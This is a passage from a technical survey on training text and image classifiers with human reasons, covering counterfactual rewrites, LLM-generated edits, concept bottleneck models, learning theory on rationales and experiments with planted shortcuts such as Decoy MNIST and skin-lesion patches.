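If x_c is the film's genre, this is the intended result. But x_c may also be weak evidence about the label, which the editor did not need to remove. For example, one of the reviews in the table above says there is "hardly any action". This mild criticism appears in both the favorable and the unfavorable version, so the pair doesn't train the model to count it against the film.

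Qiu and colleagues add a contrastive loss, which pulls the model's internal representations of texts with the same label together and pushes those of texts with different labels apart. For text i, it is

L_CL = −average over p of log[ e^(s_ip/τ) / (e^(s_ip/τ) + Σₙ e^(s_in/τ)) ]

Here p runs over the other texts in the batch with the same label, and n over those with a different label, including the text's own revision. The similarity s is the cosine of the angle between two representations, and τ controls how strongly the loss separates them. The full loss is λL_CL + (1 − λ)L_CE, where L_CE is cross-entropy.

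A text differs from its revision only in the edited words, but it differs from the other texts in many ways, so the model has to compare a wider range of features. This is meant to teach it how edited words combine with their context, as "good" does with "not" in "not that good". Larger batches reduce the influence of the edited words because each revision is then one of many texts with the opposite label. Qiu and colleagues derive this effect for a single linear layer, so their proof does not establish what a deep network will learn. The loss also treats useful context and shortcuts alike, so it relies on the pairing to make genre words about equally common under both labels.

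They compare their method with two earlier ones that use the pairs differently. Gradient supervision, by Teney and colleagues, trains the model so that its input gradient points in the direction from the original to the revision. The edit works much like a rationale because it shows which changes to the input should affect the output. Fan and colleagues treat the originals and the revisions as two environments and look for a rule that works well in both. A rule based on genre fails because the association between genre and verdict reverses between the two.

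Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *SALAD*, compare each text with two altered copies. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, writes a copy with the opposite label, and a program makes another with the same label by blanking out some words that should not matter. The loss is

max(0, average of [d(x, x⁺) − d(x, x⁻)] + α)

where d is the distance between representations, x⁺ is the copy with the same label, x⁻ is the copy with the opposite label, and α is the required margin. To choose which words to blank out, the researchers remove one part of speech at a time, such as all the verbs, and measure how far the accuracy of an ordinary classifier falls. Parts of speech that make little difference count as irrelevant. This procedure could easily miss an identity term. If adjectives in general matter to a toxicity classifier, "gay" counts as relevant along with the insults.

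### Rewrites by language models

Human editing is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *AutoCAD*, do so in four steps:

1. They train a classifier on the original data and use its gradients to find the words that most affect each prediction.
2. They train a text generator to fill in these words when they are hidden, given the label. An extra loss term penalizes it for restoring the original words when the label is wrong.
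3. They hide the same words again, supply a different label and let the generator fill the gaps.
4. They keep a rewrite only if the classifier assigns it the new label.

One premise described a group of cyclists and implied the hypothesis "The men riding together". The program changed the hypothesis to "The men riding horses", which contradicts the premise. On the inference data, the words the classifier selected matched human rationales only moderately, with a score of 0.46 where 1 is a perfect match.

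The same classifier selects the words to replace and checks the rewrite, so a shortcut can affect both steps. Suppose the classifier relies on the word "gay" and correctly labels a post that insults gay people. It may select only that word, accept a rewrite that replaces "gay" with "tall" but keeps the insult, and label the rewrite harmless. Training on the new pair would then strengthen the shortcut. Wen and colleagues try to reduce this risk by using only examples that the classifier labels correctly, but this post could still be included because the shortcut produces the correct label.

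Newer methods let a language model make repeated attempts at a revision. In *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), a language model revises a text, and a separate classifier then labels the revision. If the classifier's prediction has not changed, the language model receives feedback and tries again. The feedback may be the classifier's confidence, a list of the words that mattered most, or a critique written by the language model. The loop stops at the first success, because further editing can undo it. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model writing the revisions, the classifier's prediction changed for at least 99% of the film reviews and 85% of the news articles, compared with at most 92% and 64% for three earlier methods.

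A revision can change a classifier's prediction without changing the true label. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 90 people to label revisions written by five language models. They judged that the label had changed in every revised inference example, but in only 42% to 73% of revised film-review sentences, depending on the model and the prompting method. The researchers then tested 15 models as judges. Those that were unrelated to the model that wrote the revisions and had not been trained on the dataset agreed best with people, but even the best judge was off by 22.78 percentage points on average. Models with high accuracy on the original task were not necessarily good judges of revisions.

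*NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how small automatic edits fail. A reviewer had "unfortunately" needed to rent a games console to play a game, and could not wait to buy the game for another console. An earlier program changed "unfortunately" to "fortunately", which left the review favorable. Howard and colleagues' program makes larger changes. It must keep topic words, such as the console's name, but generates the rest with a language model trained only on text of the opposite sentiment. In its version, the reviewer ended by saying they "can't recommend" the game.

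The errors are especially serious for harmful content. In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) had three models revise sexist and hateful posts. For each task, they checked 100 revisions from each model, which two of the researchers labeled without seeing the originals. ChatGPT failed to change the label in 14% of the sexism cases and 42% of the hate speech cases, and the two smaller models did worse. For example, Polyjuice, one of the smaller models, revised "I do not like female engineering teachers" by replacing "engineering" with "managers". ChatGPT also made larger edits than people did, averaging 14.5 words or word pieces for hate speech compared with 6.7.

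Those models are now old, and language models can do well at a related task. *UNMASK* (2026) uses one language model to remove a suspected shortcut from a text without changing its label, and a second to check the result. A human reviewer found that the original label still applied to 94 of 100 accepted edits, including 49 of the 50 online comments in the sample. Keeping a label is easier than reversing it with a small edit, so this result does not show that developers can skip checking edits meant to change the label.

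Even a correctly labeled revision can introduce a shortcut. Sen and colleagues found that both people and ChatGPT often made sexist posts harmless by deleting the gender words. Removing "female" from the sentence about engineering teachers makes it no longer sexist, but a model trained on the pair can learn to associate "female" with sexism. In ChatGPT's version, the writer instead has no preference between female and male teachers. Because "female" then appears in both the sexist and the harmless sentence, a model has to use the writer's attitude to tell them apart. Editors revising examples for harm classifiers should therefore be told not only to change as little as possible, but also to vary their edits and often to keep the group's name.

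### Predicting concepts before the label

Concept labels specify the reason a change matters, which a rewritten example leaves unstated. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a concept bottleneck model as f(g(x)), where g predicts the concepts from an input x and f predicts the label from the concepts. To turn an ordinary network into a concept bottleneck model, developers resize one of its layers to have one unit per concept and train each unit to match its concept's label.

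For training example i, let cᵢ be the true concepts and yᵢ the true label. L_Y measures the error in the label and L_C the error in a single concept, with j running over the concepts. Koh and colleagues compare three ways to train the two parts:

- Independent: choose g to minimize Σᵢ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ), and separately choose f to minimize Σᵢ L_Y(f(cᵢ), yᵢ).
- Sequential: train g in the same way, then choose f to minimize Σᵢ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) with g fixed.
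- Joint: choose f and g together to minimize Σᵢ [L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)].

In independent training, f learns from the true concepts and is exposed to g's mistakes only after training. In sequential training, f can adapt to those mistakes. In joint training, g's concepts can also change to improve the final prediction. The joint model approaches an ordinary classifier as λ approaches zero, and the sequential model as λ grows.

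A small harm classifier with three concepts illustrates the difference. Its f computes the log-odds that a post is hateful as −4 + 3c₁ + 3c₂ − 4c₃. Suppose a woman writes that a stranger threatened her family because of their religion, and quotes him. The post is harmless, but g fails to detect the quotation.

| Concept | Weight in f | True value | Predicted by g |
|---|---|---|---|
| c₁: targets a protected group | 3 | 1 | 0.9 |
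| c₂: threat | 3 | 1 | 0.8 |
| c₃: quotes someone else | −4 | 1 | 0.1 |

With the true concepts, the log-odds are −2 and the probability of hate is 0.12. With the predicted concepts, the log-odds are 0.7 and the probability is 0.67, so the classifier would flag the post.

If this post is in the training set, independent training gives f a label loss of 0.13, because f receives the true concepts as input. In sequential training the loss is 1.10, and f can lower it by giving less weight to threats. Joint training can also lower it by reducing g's threat score, even though the threat in the post is real. Only the λ term penalizes this.

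### Correcting a concept in the finished model

A moderator who reads the post can change c₃ from 0.1 to 1 and leave the other predictions unchanged. The log-odds fall to −2.9 and the probability to 0.05. The correction works because the label depends on the text only through the concepts. If a model predicts concepts and labels separately from a shared representation, editing a concept does not affect the label.

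Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections on 36,369 knee X-rays, using models that predicted the severity of arthritis from ten concepts such as bone spurs. Replacing two of the predicted concepts with radiologists' readings reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. The independent model was slightly less accurate than the others before corrections but the most accurate after all ten concepts were replaced. In a joint model trained with λ = 0.01, corrections slightly increased the error, because the units no longer matched the concepts they were named after.

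In classification tasks, the sequential and joint models pass log-odds rather than probabilities to f, so a moderator cannot mark a concept as true by entering a 1. Koh and colleagues instead set a true concept to the 95th percentile of its values in training and a false one to the 5th. When they passed probabilities, corrections to a bird classifier worked better, but its error rate before correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

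The list of concepts may be incomplete. For instance, a post can be hateful because it compares people to vermin, which none of the three concepts in the example covers. Developers can add a direct path from the text to the label, but this path may also respond to the quotation or the threat, in which case correcting a concept would have only part of its intended effect.

A bottleneck can still contain shortcuts. Koh and colleagues require only that a concept help predict the label, not that it cause the label. If developers chose "mentions a protected group" as a concept, f could rely on identity terms just as an ordinary classifier does. The first part of the model can also use a shortcut to predict a sound concept, for example by treating every mention of a group as an attack on it. Concept predictions between 0 and 1 can carry extra information about the input. *A Closer Look at the Intervention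 Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes rounding them to 0 or 1 as a way to prevent this, with some loss of accuracy.

### Correcting which concepts a model uses

Changing a concept's value fixes one prediction, but if the model gives a concept weight it should not have, developers need to change the model itself. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) does this by applying explanation regularization to concepts.

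The images are computer-generated scenes of simple objects. Scenes in one class contain a large cube and a large cylinder, and the cube is gray in every training image of that class. A heat map of the pixels that influenced the prediction would highlight the cube whether the model relied on its shape or its color. Marking those pixels as irrelevant would rule out both, because no mask can separate a color and a shape that occupy the same pixels.

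Their model first converts the image into a table with one row per object and columns for attributes such as shape, size, material and color. A second network classifies the scene from the table, and an attribution method scores each cell. A person can then give the feedback "never focus on the color", which a program turns into a mask for the color columns in every image. The correction loss is

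L_expl = λ Σᵢ r(Aᵢᵛ, eᵢʰ) + (1 − λ) Σᵢ r(Aᵢˢ, eᵢᵍ)

The first sum compares a person's marks on the pixels, Aᵛ, with the first network's attributions, eʰ. The second compares the person's marks on the table, Aˢ, with the second network's attributions, eᵍ. The function r can be the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues or a squared error, and λ balances the two kinds of feedback.

A harm classifier could use a similar rule. If it recorded the target group and the kind of attack in separate columns, developers could stop it from relying on which group a post attacks while still letting it consider that the post attacks a group. But the method depends on an accurate table. Stammer and colleagues trained the first network on labeled scenes of the same kind and assumed it was nearly perfect. Extracting threats and targets from real posts is much harder than recognizing cubes in those scenes.

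### Concepts named by a language model

Koh and colleagues needed people to label the concepts in the training data. Recent text classifiers often get both the list of concepts and their values from a language model. In Text Bottleneck Models, by Ludan and colleagues, GPT-4 proposes the concepts and scores each text on them, and a linear classifier predicts the label from the scores. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) notes that this method takes several queries per text and had been applied to only 250 texts per dataset. The paper's method handles more than 500,000 texts by training a concept layer without querying GPT-4 about each one.

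An earlier version, *Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability* (2024), explains where the concept scores come from. A program converts each concept and each text into a list of numbers, and the score is how similar the two lists are. ChatGPT assigns each concept to a class, and the program sets a text's score to zero for every concept outside the text's own class. This correction raised accuracy, but it uses the text's label to determine its concept scores. If "threat" belongs to the hateful class, the woman's post about the stranger gets a threat score of zero because it is labeled harmless, even though it describes a threat. Such scores cannot help a model learn that a harmless post may describe a threat.

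In *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2025), social scientists chose adjectives that describe hate speech and counter speech (replies that oppose hate). A language model estimates how well each adjective fits a post, without seeing the label. A small classifier then learns which adjectives matter for each class, and a penalty limits how many it uses. Adding an ordinary text representation to the adjectives improved performance by 1.8% on average, so the adjectives had missed some useful information. However, it also lets the classifier predict the label from the text without relying on the adjectives.

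Concept values from a language model can be wrong. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) estimates how reliable each value is and accounts for this during training. Most designs are also limited to a single concept stage near the output. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) places concepts at several layers of the network.

### One post under three kinds of supervision

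The woman's post about the stranger shows how the three kinds of human information differ. A rationale marks where the evidence is. For example, an annotator might highlight the words "he told us", which show that the woman is reporting someone else's threat. But only the post's label indicates whether those words are evidence for or against the post being hateful.

A rewrite shows a change that would flip the label. An editor could delete "he told us" and the quotation marks, making the threat the writer's own. The harmless and hateful versions then contain the same threatening words, so a classifier that looks only at those words cannot get both right. However, the pair includes no name for the difference and doesn't show how important the unchanged words are relative to each other.

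A concept label identifies the intermediate fact that matters, in this case that the writer is quoting someone else. The same label can apply to a news report and a court transcript that share no words with the post, so the model can learn from all three. But the label does not show where the quotation is in the text. If most training examples use quotation marks, the model may learn to rely on them and miss a threat reported without them.

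## What theory says about supervision on reasons

Researchers study supervision on reasons mathematically by representing each text as a few numbers and calculating which rule training will find. These models are far simpler than any real classifier, but researchers can use them to work out when human information helps and when it does harm.

### Why training uses the shortcut

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, describe each example by a list of robust features, x_r, and a list of shortcut features, x_s. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and

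x_r = yμ_r + noise

x_s = yμ_s + noise

Here μ_r and μ_s are the feature means when the label is 1, and the noise is Gaussian and independent across features. The relation between x_r and y stays the same in new data, but the relation between x_s and y may change. The training data contain no information about this difference.

A linear model computes w·x, and least squares chooses the weights w that minimize the average squared difference between w·x and y. If the noise has variance 1 and μ_r and μ_s both have length 1, the solution is w = (μ_r/3, μ_s/3), which relies on the two kinds of feature equally. A model that ignored the shortcut would have the weights (μ_r/2, 0).

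Least squares uses the shortcut because both kinds of feature are noisy measurements of the same label, and combining them predicts the label better than using either alone. If the sign of w·x decides the class, the model that uses both is 92% accurate on data from the same source, and the ideal model is 84% accurate. The first model's accuracy falls to 76% if the shortcut becomes pure noise, and to 50% if the shortcut reverses and points to the wrong label. The ideal model's accuracy stays at 84% in both cases.

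In this setting, a rewritten example is the original plus an edit vector, with the label flipped. The best edit adds −2yμ_r to the robust features and nothing to the shortcut. For examples with label 1, this moves the center of the robust features from μ_r to −μ_r, where real examples of the other class are centered. The shortcut features stay near μ_s. The shortcut therefore cancels out, as genre does in the paired film reviews, and least squares recovers the ideal weights exactly.

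The size of the edit matters too. If editors move the robust features only half as far, those features average zero in the revisions, while the shortcut still matches the old label, which is now wrong. With one feature of each kind, least squares gives the robust feature a weight of 0.36 and the shortcut a weight of −0.09, so the model still uses the shortcut, but in the opposite direction.

### Editing only some of the reasons

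A pair doesn't teach the model to use evidence that the editor left unchanged, such as "hardly any action" in the film review. In Joshi and He's example, the premise is that two children are eating a pizza, and an editor contradicts it by changing "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis. The model learns nothing about the number of children from this pair.

In the linear model, let x_r1 be the robust features that editors change and x_r2 the robust features they leave alone. In the combined data, neither x_r2 nor the shortcut x_s is related to the label, so least squares gives both a weight of zero. Without the edits, the classifier would have used both. Incomplete editing therefore removes some robust features from the classifier along with the shortcut, and the net effect depends on how much each contributed.

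Joshi and He's Proposition 1 compares the error from training with incomplete edits to the error from training without any edits. The error is the average squared difference between a model's output and the ideal model's output on data in which the shortcut is pure noise. The proposition again assumes that the noise has variance 1 and that μ_r and μ_s have length 1. Let a be the squared length of μ_r1, which is the share of the robust signal that the edited features carry. Training with incomplete edits gives the larger error if a is less than (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.767.

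The effect is real, but the printed threshold is wrong. Without edits the error is 1/6, as the proof states. With incomplete edits, the assumptions of the model lead to

error = (1 − a) / (2(1 + a))

which is larger than 1/6 only if a is less than 1/2. The proof omits the correlation between the edited and the unedited robust features. They are independent among examples with the same label, but across the whole dataset they rise and fall together because both follow the label. Classification accuracy confirms the correction, since it crosses over at the same point.

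| Training data | Error | Accuracy when the shortcut is noise |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0.167 | 76% |
| With edits, a = 0.25 | 0.300 | 69% |
| With edits, a = 0.5 | 0.167 | 76% |
| With edits, a = 0.6 | 0.125 | 78% |
| With edits to all robust features | 0 | 84% |

These results also depend on how the new data differ from the old. If the shortcut reverses instead of turning into noise, the classifier trained on originals drops to 50%, and even edits with a = 0.25 clearly improve it. If the shortcut keeps working, the classifier trained on originals alone gets 92%, and every kind of edit makes it worse. Joshi and He also found signs of the problem in real data, where models trained on one kind of edit sometimes did worse on other kinds than models trained without edits.

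Edits that keep the label the same must instead change the spurious features. In *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025) show that changes that should not affect the outcome, such as rotating a photograph of a cat, can reduce the bias from a hidden common cause if they act on the spurious features. In Joshi and He's model, the equivalent edit adds −2yμ_s to the shortcut and keeps the label. This also yields the ideal weights and leaves every robust feature usable. However, developers have to recognize the shortcut first, as they do when marking irrelevant words.

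### Noise in the causal features

Joshi and He assume that the label produces the features, as when a reviewer's opinion determines the words of the review. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, also consider the reverse, in which the text determines the label, as it does when an annotator reads a review and judges it. In this second model, a hidden common cause z influences a causal feature x₁ and a non-causal feature x₂, but only x₁ affects the label:

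x₁ = bz + noise

x₂ = cz + noise

y = ax₁ + noise

The numbers a, b and c set the strength of each link. For film reviews, x₁ might be the words of praise and x₂ the genre. If the learner observes x₁ exactly, least squares gives x₂ a weight of zero, because x₂ adds nothing once x₁ is known. A shortcut such as x₂ helps only when the learner measures x₁ imperfectly.

Suppose that a, b and c are all 1 and that every noise term has variance 1. With perfect measurement, the weights on x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 0. If x₁ has measurement error with variance 1, the weights become 0.6 and 0.2, and as the error variance grows without limit, they approach 0 and 0.5. If both features have measurement error with variance 1, the weights are 0.625 and 0.125, so the causal feature x₁ gets slightly more weight than when only x₁ has that error.

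Kaushik and colleagues argue that an imperfect internal representation has an effect similar to measurement error, even though a classifier can read every word of a review. For example, a network may recognize the word "horror" every time but often miss sarcasm, and the genre then helps it guess what it failed to understand. Editing the causal feature breaks its link with z, so the genre no longer carries information about the label, even if the network still misses sarcasm.

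If the argument is right, replacing the words that people edited with random words should push a classifier toward shortcuts and hurt it most on data from other sources. Replacing the other words should do relatively less harm there. Kaushik and colleagues tested this with a support vector machine trained on the film reviews. It scored 87.8% on reviews from the same source and 79.9% on Yelp reviews. When they replaced all the edited words in the training reviews, accuracy fell by about 11 points on film reviews and 28.7 points on Yelp. When they replaced all the unedited words instead, it fell by about 10 points on film reviews and rose by 1.5 points on Yelp.

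Losing any informative words would lower accuracy, so the relevant result is the difference between the two test sets. The pattern was weaker with BERT, where replacing the unedited words lowered accuracy by 16.1 points on film reviews and 13.6 on Yelp. Words picked by attention or gradients did not produce the predicted pattern, which suggests that people had identified something these methods missed.

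The experiment shows that the edited words contain the evidence that transfers to Yelp, but not that they are causal in the model's sense. A shortcut can also transfer, as Kaushik and colleagues note. A link between genre and verdict in book reviews may hold for audiobooks, though not for kitchen appliances. Kaushik and colleagues call their analysis speculative because real text does not reduce neatly to one causal and one non-causal number.

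### Fewer labels from the same source

Another line of theory asks how many labels a learner can save if it also receives reasons. Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, treat an explanation as a restriction on the set of rules the learner may choose from. With fewer candidates, a bad rule is less likely to fit the training labels by luck. Their main result says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

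err(h) ≤ err(h*_(τ−ε)) + 2Rₙ(H_(τ+ε)) + 2√(ln(4/δ) / 2n)

The left side is the chosen rule's error rate on new data from the same source, and n is the number of labels. H_τ is the set of rules whose average disagreement with the explanations is at most τ, and h*_τ is the best rule in that set. Rₙ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the rules in a set can fit random labels. The allowance ε is needed because people explain only some examples, and a rule that satisfies the explanations on those examples may violate them on others.

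For linear models, Pukdee and colleagues consider an explanation that gives the direction of the weights to within an angle τ. If the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere with many dimensions, the explanation multiplies the complexity term by about sin τ. An explanation accurate to within 30 degrees therefore halves the term, which would then be as small with a quarter of the labels as it was without the explanation. Such an explanation contains much more information than most rationales, since marking a word as irrelevant doesn't specify how to weigh the others.

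The condition for neural networks is stricter. For a network with one hidden layer of m units, the new bound improves on the standard one only if the gradients match the explanation to within 2B/(3m) almost everywhere, where B limits the total size of the output weights. For a fixed B, the gradients of a network with ten times as many units must match the explanation ten times as closely. Both bounds are upper limits on the error, so an improved bound suggests that explanations reduce the number of labels needed but doesn't prove it.

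An explanation can also rule out the best classifier. If that classifier violates the explanation and τ is small, the first term of the bound rises while the second falls. Pukdee and colleagues therefore expect imperfect explanations to help mainly when labels are scarce. The guarantee covers only data from the same source as the training data, so a classifier that meets it may still rely on shortcuts.

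*Learning with feature feedback* (Poulis and Dasgupta, 2017) shows how highlighted words can make learning easier. It models a document as a mixture of T topics, some of which predict one of k labels while the rest are ambiguous. Learning which topics predict which label is NP-hard from labels alone, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. If annotators also highlight a telling word, such as "filibuster" in an article about politics, an efficient algorithm can count how often each topic goes with each label. When all the predictive topics are equally common, the algorithm needs a number of labeled documents proportional to P ln(Tk), where P is the number of predictive topics. Doubling the number of ambiguous topics hardly increases the number of labeled documents needed.

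They also analyze a linear classifier that penalizes large weights less on features people marked as relevant. If the relevant features account for 1% of the squared length of every input, reducing the penalty on their squared weights by a factor of 100 lowers the complexity bound about sevenfold. This guarantee also holds only for data from the same source as the training data.

### Learning from one correction at a time

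*Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, 2018) studies a learner that receives a reason only after a mistake. The learner might classify a seahorse as a mammal and cite a horse as a similar case. The teacher replies that a seahorse is a fish and that, unlike a horse, it lives in water. This distinguishing feature only has to separate the group of fish that includes seahorses from the group of mammals that includes horses, not all fish from all mammals.

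The learner keeps a list of past examples, each with a rule made of features the teacher has named. If a new case satisfies a rule, the learner predicts that example's label. If the prediction is wrong, it adds the opposite of the teacher's feature to the rule. If the case satisfies no rule, the learner predicts a default label and starts a new rule if that label is wrong. When the teacher's categories consist of m groups, there are at most m rules with at most m features each. Every mistake adds one feature, so the learner makes at most m² mistakes, even if the number of possible features is infinite.

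This bound holds for any sequence of examples, even if their source changes halfway through, as long as the teacher's groups and features still apply. It is closer to a guarantee of robustness than the results on label savings are. But it requires a teacher who corrects every mistake as it happens, whereas the other methods aim to produce a classifier that works without a teacher.

*Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) extends the theory to arbitrary kinds of teacher. It constructs a problem in which an adversary can force unlimited mistakes on a learner that sees only labels, while the best learner with feature feedback makes at most one. The benefit of reasons is therefore unlimited in principle, though this extreme case depends on a teacher who never errs.

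### What the proofs assume about rationales

The guarantees depend, to varying degrees, on rationales being complete, correct and stable. Joshi and He's ideal result requires edits to every robust feature. Poulis and Dasgupta assume that annotators do not systematically avoid any informative topic. If annotators of hateful posts always highlight slurs and never comparisons with vermin, more such highlighting will not teach the learner about the comparisons. Dasgupta and colleagues' method can start with a single feature, because each omission eventually causes a mistake that the teacher corrects.

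Scattered annotation errors do less damage than repeated ones. Poulis and Dasgupta's model requires that whenever annotators select a predictive topic, its correct label is at least four times as likely as any wrong one. An annotator who occasionally highlights an irrelevant word does not violate this condition, but a shared habit of highlighting the wrong topic can. For the learner that receives corrections, Dasgupta and Sabato prove in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2020) that even with an imperfect teacher, there is a limit on mistakes that does not depend on the number of features. Bar Oz and colleagues show that this tolerance does not extend to every kind of teacher. In ordinary online learning, a problem with a finite mistake limit under perfect labels also has a method whose average excess of mistakes shrinks to zero when labels are imperfect, but some problems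 with feature feedback have no such method.

Errors can also compound when a program supplies the rationales. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Plyler and Chi, 2025) analyzes a procedure in which a model selects the words that support a label, a program rewrites them to flip the label, and a new model trains on the result and repeats the process. If the first model's error rate is below a threshold, later models select the shortcut less and less often. Above that threshold, they select it more often. The analysis assumes that the intended evidence predicts the original labels better than the shortcut does, which is not true of the most serious shortcuts.

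No one has proved that the features people mark will remain predictive when the data change. Joshi and He include this stability in their definition of a robust feature. Kaushik and colleagues expect the link between words and sentiment to be more stable than the link between genre and quality, which is plausible for film reviews. The assumption is less safe for harmful content, where reclaimed slurs break the link between a correctly marked word and the label.

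## Experiments with planted shortcuts

To test whether supervision on reasons works, researchers often add a feature to the training data that gives away the label, then make the feature random, missing or reversed in the test data. An ordinary classifier loses accuracy, and the researchers measure how much of the lost accuracy they can recover by giving the classifier information about reasons.

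Researchers who plant a shortcut know exactly where it is, so they can use a program to mark it perfectly. They can also train the same model on clean data to see what a full recovery would look like. Many of these studies report worst-group accuracy, which is the classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst. A group is a combination of label and shortcut, such as water birds photographed on land. Average accuracy can hide a classifier's reliance on a shortcut if the shortcut points to the wrong label in only a few test examples.

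### Gray squares, flowers and colored corners

Ross and colleagues built Decoy MNIST by adding a 4-by-4 gray square to a random corner of every image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In the training images, the shade of the square was 255 − 25y for digit y, from white for 0 to dark gray for 9. In the test images, the shade was random. Their small network scored 98% in training and 96% on test images without the squares. With the squares, training accuracy rose to 99.6%, but test accuracy fell to 55%. When they marked the squares as irrelevant and penalized the network's gradients there, test accuracy returned to about 96%.

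Rieger and colleagues repeated the test with a convolutional network. Over thirty runs, accuracy averaged 60.1% without a penalty, 99.0% with the gradient penalty and 97.2% with their own penalty, which uses contextual decomposition. They describe the task as relatively simple because the squares are always in the corners and never overlap the digit.

For the Iris-Cancer test, Ross and colleagues combined a table of measurements of two iris species with a table of measurements of benign and malignant breast tumors. Each of the 100 rows described one flower and one tumor, and one species was always paired with benign tumors and the other with malignant ones. The network's average test accuracy over 350 random splits was 92%, but accuracy fell to 81% when they removed the four flower measurements from the test rows. A network trained with a penalty for relying on those measurements had nearly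 the same accuracy with and without them.

Both tests rely on someone having annotated the shortcut in every training example. Ross and colleagues also tried fewer annotations on the images with colored corners. They needed about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the data, to switch the network from the corner rule to the top-row rule, but 50 were enough when every training batch included annotated images. Over a wide range of settings, the network used a mixture of both rules, so a penalty that is too weak or covers too few examples may only reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut.

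Experiments on the same images also confirm that annotations can reduce the number of labeled examples needed. With every pixel except the corners marked as irrelevant, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without annotations. But marking only the corners as irrelevant made accuracy worse until the training set was large enough. Ross and colleagues suggest that the remaining rule is harder to learn, since three pixels can differ in 24 ways while four corners can match in only 4.

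A program that can find the shortcut can also change it directly. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) planted similar squares in pictures of clothing, which cut test accuracy to 48%. They then added copies of the training pictures with the same labels but random values in the squares. One copy per picture raised accuracy to 82%, and three raised it to 85%, the same as the gradient penalty. In this test, the benefit came from knowing where the shortcut was, and it made little difference whether that knowledge was used to alter the pictures or to penalize gradients.

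### Skin lesions and sugar beets

Some shortcuts get into real data by accident, such as the colored patches in skin-lesion photographs, and researchers can run the same experiment once they notice them. Rieger and colleagues used 19,372 images of benign lesions and 2,282 of malignant ones, and measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cancers against false alarms.

| Training method | F1 on test images without patches | F1 on all test images |
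|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary training, leaving out images with patches | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Gradient penalty on the patches | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty on the patches | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Leaving out the images with patches gave at least half of the improvement without requiring attributions. The contextual decomposition penalty scored 0.02 higher than that, in three runs whose scores varied by up to 0.012. The gradient penalty's poor result is hard to interpret, because memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to use small batches and try few settings. The collection also has no images of the most dangerous case, a cancer next to a patch, so the test doesn't cover it.

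Schramowski and colleagues studied discs cut from sugar beet leaves, some of which they had infected with a fungus. A network given hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths beyond the visible ones, told healthy discs from infected ones with 99% accuracy. This was suspiciously high, since about half of the infected discs had no visible spots. Heat maps showed that the network recognized infected discs by the nutrient gel under the leaf, which reflected light differently once the disease had developed.

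A plant biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a classification, so the researchers penalized the network for using it. Accuracy fell to 95%, and the heat maps for infected samples moved to the spots on the leaf. The researchers had no test images free of the shortcut, so they replaced the background in the existing ones. When they filled it with the average color of the full image, the original network scored 50%, no better than guessing, and the corrected one scored 82%. When they used the average color of the background, the scores were 81% and 87%. The measured improvement therefore depends heavily on the fill color.

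The penalty worked less well on ordinary color photographs of the same leaves. No setting made the network fully ignore the background, and accuracy fell only from 89% to 87%. Much of the evidence in the leaf tissue lies outside the visible range, so this network had little besides the background to use. To work well, a penalty on bad evidence needs images that contain enough good evidence to replace it.

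### Planted words and stronger penalties

Text classifiers respond to planted words in much the same way. Rieger and colleagues inserted misleading words into sentences from film reviews and used them to train a small recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word. In one version, favorable sentences contained the word "text" and unfavorable ones "video". Penalizing reliance on the two words raised accuracy on clean sentences from 56.6% with ordinary training to 75.4%. When "the" and "a" indicated whether a sentence was favorable, the penalty raised accuracy from 57.8% to 68.2%. When "he" and "she" were the planted words, the penalty raised accuracy on sentences containing those pronouns from 64.2% to 78.0%, although they occurred in only about 2% of the training data.

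*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) tested a stronger gradient penalty. It is based on the largest change in the gradient when the irrelevant features vary within a set range, rather than on the gradient at the training example alone. The table gives average accuracy over the groups, then worst-group accuracy, for the version that searches for damaging changes.

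| Data | Ordinary training | Original gradient penalty | Stronger penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | 63.9 / 22.4 | 92.2 / 85.4 | 93.5 / 89.5 |
| Film reviews with a planted shortcut | 50.0 / 0.1 | 71.4 / 64.7 | 86.8 / 83.0 |
| Skin lesions | 82.0 / 51.7 | 72.5 / 63.0 | 85.7 / 66.7 |
| Plant images | 70.8 / 52.5 | 74.5 / 64.8 | 79.6 / 79.2 |

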